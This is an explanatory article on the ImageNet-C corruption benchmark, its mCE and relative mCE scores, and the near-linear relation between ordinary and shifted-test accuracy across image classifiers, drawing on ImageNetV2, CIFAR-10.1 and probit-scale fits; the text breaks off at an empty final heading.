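# ImageNet-C and how far ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on changed images

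## Image classifiers, test sets and changed images

ImageNet-C is a benchmark that measures how often an image classifier correctly labels photographs altered by noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* because the usual tests used only clean photographs. Researchers have since tested many classifiers on ImageNet-C and other collections of changed images. The classifiers that do best on ordinary photographs tend to do best on the changed ones too, so it is less clear what ImageNet-C measures beyond ordinary accuracy.

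### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled images and adjusts those numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Standard training, formally called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training images and includes no step aimed at robustness.

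ImageNet is a database of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). But "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on a smaller part, the 1,000 categories of an annual competition that began in 2010. From 2012 that part had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs came from Flickr and from search engines, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk voted on whether each one contained the named object. Some of the categories are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog.

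The organisers kept the test images' labels hidden, so most researchers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images and call that the test accuracy. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, did this in most of its experiments. ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of these validation images.

CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, is far smaller than ImageNet. It has 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels. They fall into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Training a network on such small images takes little computation, so researchers who want to compare hundreds of networks often start with CIFAR-10.

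Top-1 error is the share of test images on which the classifier's best guess differs from the label, and top-1 accuracy is 100% minus that share. Top-5 error, the competition's main measure, counts a mistake only when the label is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. Top-1 error is much higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich list 43.5% for AlexNet, which won in 2012, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, from the family of networks that won in 2015.

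Part of that remaining error comes from the labelling scheme, which gives each image exactly one label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels. A classifier that answers "desk" for a photograph of a desk with a laptop on it may be marked wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, so outright mistakes are rare.

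### What a test score is evidence for

A large network can memorise its training images, so its error on them is a poor guide to its error on new ones. Researchers therefore count its mistakes on a test set of images kept out of training. They use the error on this finite sample to estimate the expected error, which is the average over all the images that the same source could supply.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalizing from a test set to the source of its images. The test images must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, meaning the full range of images and labels that a collection procedure can produce, with the probability of each. There must also be enough test images. This third condition is easy to meet, since with 10,000 images a 95% confidence interval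 for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. The second is more restrictive because it limits the conclusion to the distribution that supplied the test images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to collect the ImageNet test set a second time. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions, and assembled 10,000 new images, now known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell, though it should have stayed about the same. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, the network with the best original score, from 82.9% to 72.2%.

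To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three terms. Write S for the old test set and D for the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. Then

error(S) − error(S′) = (error(S) − error(D)) + (error(D) − error(D′)) + (error(D′) − error(S′))

They call these terms, from left to right, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap. The generalization gap comes from chance in drawing the new sample, which could explain only a point or so of the eleven-point drop. The adaptivity gap is more worrying, because for years researchers had kept whatever design choices raised the score on the same validation images, which weakens the independence condition. But if this were the main cause, the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost somewhat less than the old ones. The distribution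 gap is therefore the most likely explanation. Recht and colleagues supported it by showing that they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly if they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. A small difference in how people selected the photographs was enough to lower every network's accuracy by about as much as years of research had raised it.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and its test data. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out test data from the same distribution as the task's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different distribution. An ImageNet classifier's ID accuracy is its accuracy on the ordinary validation images, and it has a separate OOD accuracy for each shifted test set, such as ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-C.

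Shifts in image data are routine outside benchmarks. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery described a model trained on data from Cambridge that begins to fail when the season changes and there is snow on the ground. She also described an update to the cameras on Google's Street View cars, which changes the statistics of every image they take.

Many current models are trained on more than one dataset. Pretraining is a first round of training on data from outside the task, usually a much larger collection. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the task's own data. For example, a network might be pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Zero-shot use skips fine-tuning. A model pretrained on images with captions, for instance, can compare a photograph with the ten CIFAR-10 class names and return the closest match. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test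 set still counts as ID accuracy, because the term refers to the task's training data, regardless of what the model was trained on.

### Three ways to change a picture of a pig

A corruption is a change, such as added fog or the grain that a camera produces in dim light, that is made to an image in the same way whichever classifier will receive it. The code that adds fog may still vary its shape at random. A classifier that labels a photograph of a pig correctly may get it wrong once fog is added, and researchers measure how often each classifier is right over many foggy images.

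An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone designs against a particular classifier. In a common method that Beery describes, the attacker uses the network's parameters to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, trims the total change so that no pixel differs from the original by more than a set limit, and repeats. In her example, the attacker adds a pattern that looks like static, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, and a person sees no difference. The slides, hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, show the classifier going from 91% confidence in its original answer to 99% confidence in a new one. Random static of the same strength would rarely have any effect.

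In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use "natural" for datasets of unmodified images and "synthetic" for shifts made by modifying existing images to test robustness. The fog and the adversarial static are therefore both synthetic. Synthetic shifts are convenient for experiments because the researcher has the same pig before and after and knows exactly what changed. A natural shift comes from new photographs, perhaps of a different pig, in a barn, from behind, with a newer camera. The pose, background, light and camera have then all changed together, and no one can list every difference.

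Hendrycks and Dietterich express the contrast between corruptions and adversarial perturbations in formulas. Let f be the classifier, and let x be an image with label y, drawn at random from the distribution D. Ordinary accuracy is the probability of a correct answer:

P( f(x) = y )

Now let C be a set of corruptions, where each corruption c turns the image x into an altered image c(x). Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over these corruptions, ideally with each one weighted by how often it occurs in the real world:

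average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. The symbol δ stands for a change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ for its size, and b for a small limit on that size:

minimum over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Read literally, this last formula uses the same δ for every image. The attack on the pig is stronger because the attacker computes a separate δ for each picture. Accuracy against this attack is the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly under every permitted δ.

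Suppose a classifier gets ten clean images right. Alteration A causes errors on images 1 to 3, and alteration B causes errors on images 4 to 6. Either alteration, applied to all ten images, leaves accuracy at 70%, so the average and the worst single alteration both give 70%. But an adversary who can choose between A and B for each image causes six errors and leaves 40%. Real adversaries have far more than two options, so a classifier with respectable average-case accuracy can have worst-case accuracy near zero. Average-case accuracy matters more for an app that identifies birds, which has to handle blur and bad light, while worst-case accuracy matters more for a spam filter, because spammers try to evade it.

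### Many models on one plot

Each model has one ID accuracy and, for a given shift, one OOD accuracy. To see how the two are related, researchers test many models and plot each as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Taori and colleagues assembled 204 ImageNet models for such plots. Five invented models are enough to explain the statistics.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy on the fitted line (%) | Difference (points) |
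|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| B | 65 | 45 | 44 | +1 |
| C | 70 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| D | 75 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| E | 80 | 62 | 62 | 0 |

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average ID accuracy (70) by its difference from the average OOD accuracy (50) and adds up the products, which gives 300. The squared differences add up to 250 for ID accuracy and 366 for OOD accuracy, so r is 300 divided by the square root of 250 × 366, or about 0.99.

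The best-fitting line has a slope of 300/250, or 1.2, so each extra point of ID accuracy goes with 1.2 extra points of OOD accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that this line accounts for. The total variation is 366, and the line leaves 6 of that unexplained, which is the sum of the squared differences in the last column. R² is therefore 1 − 6/366, or about 0.98. For a straight line fitted to one predictor, R² is the square of r.

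R² can be high even when models lose a lot of accuracy, and every model in the table loses between 18 and 22 points under the shift. R² also depends on how much the models' accuracies vary. If we drop A and E and refit, the line and the differences for B, C and D stay the same, but R² falls to 0.92 because the remaining accuracies vary less. A collection that runs from AlexNet to the newest networks will therefore tend to produce a higher R² than a handful of similar networks, even when the predictions are off by as many points.

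Results for real models often fall close to a straight line too. Taori and colleagues found that many apparent gains in robustness were no larger than the models' higher accuracy on the standard test set would predict. Changing a network's architecture, for example, usually added little robustness beyond that. In the invented table, a developer could use the line to predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy to within two points. What does a robustness test add, then, if the developer already knows a model's ordinary accuracy?

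## How ImageNet-C is built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich compute two scores from a classifier's results on ImageNet-C. Mean corruption error, or mCE, reflects how many mistakes the classifier makes on corrupted photographs. Relative mCE reflects how many more mistakes it makes on them than on clean photographs. For the networks of the time, the two scores supported different conclusions, which matters for judging what the benchmark adds to ordinary accuracy.

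### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich made the dataset by writing code for 15 types of corruption and running it on the ImageNet validation images. They chose changes that often affect photographs in practice.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (grain in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, as from bit errors) |
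| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera moving quickly toward the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation (stretching or shrinking small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of every photograph. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) puts the total for 50,000 photographs at 3.75 million images. The mildest copies can be hard to tell from the original, and the harshest can be nearly unrecognisable.

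ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Researchers can use these to choose settings while developing a method and save the main 15 for the final test.

The 15 test corruptions should be kept out of training because ImageNet-C is supposed to measure how a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before. People do this easily, for example when they recognise a friend through a new Instagram filter. A network trained on the test corruptions might learn to undo only those and still fail on others, so its score would overstate its robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning networks on one type of blur was not enough for other types.

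In a 2018 version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich said that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage such training and ask researchers to say clearly if they have done it. Both versions allow extra training data, and the later one explicitly permits other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with the usual cropping and mirroring.

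Researchers can break the rule by accident. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image alterations for enlarging a training set. They did not know at the time that it included brightness and contrast changes, so they were in effect training on two of the test corruptions. They warned readers not to compare those results directly with other published ones.

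CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists 19 types for it, the main 15 plus the four extras. Testing on CIFAR-10-C takes much less computation than testing on ImageNet-C, but it may be a poor substitute, because Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in the 2018 version of their paper that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

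The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNet-P, which measures whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer when an image changes slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time or gradually tilts. The main score, the flip probability, is the share of adjacent frame pairs on which the top answer changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer on 15.6% of adjacent pairs when the scale of the image changed. The score does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that gave every frame of a sequence the same wrong label would have a perfect score on it.

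### Mean corruption error

Let E(f, c, s) be the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error, or CE, adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = [ sum over s of E(f, c, s) ] / [ sum over s of E(AlexNet, c, s) ]

The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions:

mCE(f) = [ sum over c of CE(f, c) ] / 15

Papers usually report these numbers as percentages, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better. SqueezeNet, a small network, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but has a higher mCE of 104.4.

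Hendrycks and Dietterich give these corruption errors for ResNet-50:

| Group | Corruption errors |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | Defocus 75, glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 |

They add up to 1,153, and dividing by 15 gives about 77. The published mCE is 76.7, and the small difference comes from rounding.

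ResNet-50 gets an average of about 61% of the corrupted images wrong, not 77%. We calculate its actual error rates by multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error on that corruption. They range from about 32% for brightness to 77% for impulse noise.

### Counting only the extra mistakes

Some of those errors have nothing to do with corruption. ResNet-50 already gets 23.9% of the clean photographs wrong. Relative corruption error subtracts the clean error before dividing:

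relative CE(f, c) = [ sum over s of ( E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean) ) ] / [ sum over s of ( E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean) ) ]

The subtraction happens at each of the five severities. (The paper's formula omits the inner brackets, but its published values can be reproduced only with them.) Relative mCE is the average of the 15 resulting values.

The simplified example below shows how mCE can fall while relative mCE rises. It uses real clean errors and illustrative corrupted errors, which are close to the true averages of about 79% and 61%.

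| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 43.5 | 23.9 |
| Corrupted error (%) | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| Corrupted error as a percentage of AlexNet's | 100 | 76.8 |
| Rise in error (points) | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Rise as a percentage of AlexNet's | 100 | 102.7 |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.84 | 2.57 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the corrupted images, but it starts from a much lower error on clean images, and corruption raises its error by one point more. The total number of mistakes is the useful measure for choosing a classifier for a foggy road, but the rise in error better shows whether a new design handles fog better, apart from being better at recognising things in general.

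The last row uses a definition from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue. The study also calls its measure relative corruption error, but it divides the corrupted error by the clean error instead of subtracting the clean error. On the same numbers, ResNet-50 scores 40% worse than AlexNet by this measure. The ratio grows quickly as clean error approaches zero, so it penalises accurate classifiers heavily.

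Relative mCE has the opposite weakness, because a poor classifier can score well when it has little accuracy to lose. If a classifier's error rose from 70% on clean images to 90% on corrupted ones, the 20-point rise would be only about 55% of AlexNet's in the example.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50, and beyond

The published results for several generations of networks follow the same pattern as the example. Newer models have since scored better than all of these networks, but the argument about accuracy and robustness on ImageNet-C began with this comparison.

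| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
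| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, while relative mCE rose to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement on corrupted images, and that corruption robustness had barely changed.

ResNet-50's relative corruption error is more fairly described as barely changed than as worse. It is above 100 on ten of the 15 corruptions, but three of those scores, for elastic transformation (146), JPEG compression (132) and glass blur (126), are much higher than the rest. Without those three, the average would be 97.6.

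Clean accuracy explains the lower part of the table less well. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mCE is lower (73.4 against 76.7). ResNeXt-50 is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE is 68.2. Both designs extend the ResNet approach by combining more of the network's intermediate features. The larger versions, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, have even lower mCEs.

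DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with batch normalization (a step that standardises the signals inside a network) are an even closer pair. Their clean errors differ by 0.2 points, but their mCEs differ by 8.2. So even in the original paper, ImageNet-C distinguished between networks that the ordinary test could not. It is less clear how much weight to put on any one pair, because the paper gives a single score for each network and does not show how much the scores would vary if someone trained the same design again.

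Hendrycks and Dietterich took these exceptions as a sign that corruption robustness might track future progress better than clean error does. But relative mCE compares a model only with AlexNet, whereas the later measure, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy expected from the results of many other models.

### What dividing by AlexNet does

A model's error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors, which range from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Without the division, the hardest corruptions would contribute most to the total.

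Because mCE divides a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, an equal improvement counts for more on a corruption that AlexNet handled well. A ten-point drop in error on brightness lowers a classifier's mCE by about 1.2, while the same drop on impulse noise lowers it by only about 0.7. Two classifiers with the same average error could therefore differ by half a point of mCE if one is ten points better on brightness and the other is ten points better on impulse noise.

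The effect is stronger for relative mCE. AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under brightness changes, against almost 49 under impulse noise. A ten-point rise in another network's error therefore adds 5.1 points to its relative mCE if it occurs on brightness, but 1.4 if it occurs on impulse noise. That a network from 2012 coped fairly well with brightness changes seems a weak reason to weight them more than three times as heavily. Ideally, the weights would reflect how often each corruption occurs in real photographs, as in the general definition of corruption robustness, but they do not.

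Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline can replace AlexNet, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, in which case mCE becomes the plain average error. Some papers drop AlexNet but keep the name mCE. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses the 100% error baseline and averages over 19 corruptions instead of 15. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), relative mCE is the rise in error in percentage points. With plain averages over the original 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 would have an "mCE" of about 61 and a "relative mCE" of about 37. The usual formulas give 76.7 and 105.0 for the same model, so comparing scores across formulas would wrongly suggest a huge improvement.

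### How the images are stored

The released ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight JPEG damage. A person can hardly see this damage, but it can change the results a great deal.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the released files with corruptions that they applied in memory, passing the images to the network without saving them first. They tested Inception v3, another ImageNet network, in a standard version and in a version that they had trained on images with Gaussian noise. On the harshest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained version was 57% accurate in memory and 10% accurate on the released files. Averages over the five severities show how the storage format affects the comparison between the networks:

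| Test images | Standard training, accuracy (%) | Training with noise, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, in memory | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Gaussian noise, released files | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog, in memory | 59.9 | 54.0 |
| Fog, released files | 52.4 | 52.3 |

When the corruptions are applied in memory, training with noise improves results on noisy images by 27 points and clearly worsens them on foggy ones. On the released files, the improvement is less than four points and the harm in fog disappears. A researcher could draw different conclusions about the method depending on which version they used. Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to artifacts from JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its files store the pixel values without further compression.

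Taori and colleagues treated the two versions as separate tests. They wrote their own fast code to apply most of the corruptions in memory, and also ran their models on the released files.

Fischer and Alemi note that researchers have also used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. Fischer and Alemi took their image preparation and AlexNet errors from an earlier paper by Yin and colleagues, and reported the plain average error next to the mCE. Reporting both makes the choice of divisor visible but cannot correct for differences in the images. A gap of a point or two between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. It is safer to compare networks that the same researchers tested on the same files.

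### What the averages hide

A network's average accuracy over the severities may not match its accuracy at any one of them. When Ford and colleagues reduced the contrast in memory, the standard Inception v3 was 68.2% accurate at severity 1, 53.9% at severity 3 and 9.7% at severity 5. The average was 45.2%, which doesn't show that the network almost stops working at severity 5.

Whether the most severely corrupted images belong in the average is also debatable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often obscures the object. A wrong answer is not much of a failure if nobody could tell what is in the picture, but mCE counts it the same as any other mistake.

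Averaging over corruption types can hide a serious loss on one of them. Ford and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial perturbations. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.9%, against 76.3% for a network with standard training. But at the most severe contrast setting, its accuracy was only 55.3%, against 85.7% for the standard network. Hendrycks and Dietterich published all 15 corruption errors, which at least lets readers see this kind of trade-off.

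Even a complete table of accuracies would not show how a classifier's results changed on individual photographs. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean photographs correctly, and 70 of the same photographs correctly after fog is added, the fog may have caused ten errors and corrected none, or caused 30 and corrected 20. Accuracy falls by ten points in both cases, but the classifier is much less predictable in the second.

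A paired evaluation keeps the prediction for each clean image together with the prediction for its altered copy. ImageNet-C is well suited to this, since every corrupted image has a known original, but the formula for mCE uses only the totals. In September 2026, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, examined what the pairs add. They distinguish five outcomes:

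- right on both images
- right on the clean image and wrong on the altered one
- wrong on the clean image and right on the altered one
- wrong on both, with the same answer
- wrong on both, with different answers

The fall in accuracy is the share of right-to-wrong pairs minus the share of wrong-to-right pairs. The other three outcomes do not affect it.

Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, from AlexNet to large models pretrained on images with captions, on 10,000 ImageNet images, using nine of the ImageNet-C corruption types at severities 2 and 4. On average, corruption changed whether a classifier was right on 13.9% of the images, in either direction. Separate accuracies for each class could not have determined this figure, because they left the share of images classified correctly both before and after corruption uncertain by 13.8 percentage points.

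The pairs matter more when a system acts only on confident answers. A classifier may still be right about a photograph after it changes, but with too little confidence for the system to accept the answer. To study this outside simulation, Wei and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had shown on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many camera and lighting settings. They set each classifier's confidence threshold to accept about 80% of clean images. In one print setting, a large network was right about both versions of 23.2% of the images, but its confidence fell below the threshold on the new photograph. Only 0.6% went from an accepted right answer to an accepted wrong one. For a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, the main effect here would be extra work, which accuracy alone does not measure.

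Even without knowing which predictions in the two lists belong together, one can tell that the 23.2% figure must lie between 17.8% and 26.2%. Knowing how many images in each class were right both times narrows this range to between 19.0% and 26.0%. Wei and colleagues prove that the full count of all five outcomes cannot narrow it further. Exchanging correct predictions among themselves leaves all five counts unchanged but may change which right answers lost acceptance, so finding the actual figure requires knowing which predictions belong together.

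Wei and colleagues also used the pairs to predict which images were likely to cause errors, because photographing images again is slow. For each image that a classifier labelled correctly when clean, they averaged the probability the classifier gave to the true label over 18 corrupted copies, then ranked the images by that average. The table shows the share of failures among the 20% of images with the lowest averages, under mild conditions (those in which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy).

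| Ranking method | Failures found, screen (%) | Failures found, print (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over corrupted copies | 67 | 45 |
| Average over 18 flips, shifts, rotations and similar changes | 60 | 37 |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58 | 36 |
| Random choice | about 20 | about 20 |

The scores carry information about each photograph, not just its class. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking became only slightly better than chance. Synthetic corruptions can therefore help identify which photographs models will misclassify under a physical change that the corruptions do not closely imitate.

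The ranking was hardly better than chance under the harshest print conditions, where about 96% of the images failed anyway. The corruptions also caused more errors than the flips and shifts did, so their advantage may come from their strength rather than their type. The results come from one pool of images, and people have not yet checked that the objects are still recognisable in the new photographs.

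Pairing was less useful for predicting how accurate a whole model would be. Wei and colleagues first predicted each model's accuracy on the mild recaptures from a strong set of unpaired statistics, including clean and corrupted accuracy. Adding three paired statistics reduced the average prediction error from 3.35 to 2.25 percentage points for prints but raised it slightly for screens, from 2.88 to 3.00.

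## The near-straight line between ID and OOD accuracy

A model's ID accuracy is the simplest predictor of its accuracy on changed images, and for many shifts, other statistics add little to the prediction. The first clear evidence came from the test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. Every model they tested lost accuracy on the new images, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

### Two rebuilt test sets

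The group started with CIFAR-10. Its creators had taken the images from Tiny Images, a much larger collection, and had paid students to check the labels. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested a broad range of deep networks on new images and found drops of 4 to 10 percentage points. For the 2019 study, the researchers drew the new images from Tiny Images, matched the mix of keywords within each class, and had two graduate students on the team do the checking. The test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images. These are seven of the models they tried on it:

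| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shake-Shake with cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
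| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |

All of these are neural networks except random features, an older method that fits a simple classifier to a large set of randomly generated image features. None of the seven moved more than two places.

The order on ImageNetV2 was just as stable. ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th. PNASNet fell from first to third, and NASNet-A, a similar network, rose from fourth to first. But both scored 72.2% to one decimal place, so fewer than ten of the 10,000 images separated them.

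The drops are regular enough for a simple formula to summarise them. With accuracies in percent, Recht and colleagues fitted these lines:

CIFAR-10.1 accuracy = 1.69 × CIFAR-10 accuracy − 72.7

ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, for example, is 78.3% accurate on the original ImageNet images. The formula gives 66.7% for ImageNetV2, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10.1 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNetV2. Both intervals lie above 1, so each percentage point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one.

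Recht and colleagues also checked whether the line depended on how they had picked the images. They recorded each candidate's selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who said that it showed the named object. For ImageNetV2 they had matched the selection frequencies of the original validation images, and average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they took images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it fell by only 3.2 points. When they took the ten most often selected images in each class, it rose by 2.1 points. The models' accuracies still lay close to a straight line on all three versions, although the choice of images moved that line up or down considerably.

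### The probit scale

A straight line on ordinary axes cannot hold across the full range of accuracies. The CIFAR-10.1 formula gives an OOD accuracy of zero at an ID accuracy of 43% and negative values below that, although random guessing would get 10% of images right.

The probit scale avoids this. Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy is the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. For example, 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 84%. The scale has no top or bottom, so a line can continue in both directions without giving an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

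Recht and colleagues found that their ImageNet results fitted this relation better than the plain one, across models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit, and u and v are the slope and offset of the line. Three of the published results are enough to see the difference, including one for Fisher vectors, the leading approach on ImageNet before convolutional networks.

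| Model | ImageNet (%) | Probit | ImageNetV2 (%) | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 0.95 | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.16 | 44.0 | −0.15 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | −0.38 | 24.1 | −0.70 |

We can predict the ImageNetV2 accuracy of Fisher vectors by drawing a line through the results for just PNASNet and AlexNet. The line gives 21.1% on ordinary axes, which is three points too low, and 25.3% on probit axes, which is 1.2 points too high.

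*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and probit axes on a larger collection of models. The comparison used ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set that another group assembled with different annotators. On both test sets, R² was 0.98 with ordinary axes and rounded to 1.0 with probit axes. The logit, a similar transformation common in statistics, worked equally well. The choice of axes matters most when the models range from very weak to very strong, because a curve looks almost straight over a short stretch.

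The choice of scale also affects conclusions about progress. Recht and colleagues took the slopes above 1 as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, and the best CIFAR-10 network did lose far less accuracy than random features (2.9 percentage points against 12.5). On the probit scale, though, both models fall by about 0.45, and all seven models in the CIFAR-10 table fall by 0.42 to 0.47. When accuracy is near 100%, the same probit drop corresponds to fewer percentage points. The smaller drop in percentage points still matters to anyone using the model, but it is weak evidence that better networks handle the shift in some new way.

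### Miller and colleagues' 3,000 models

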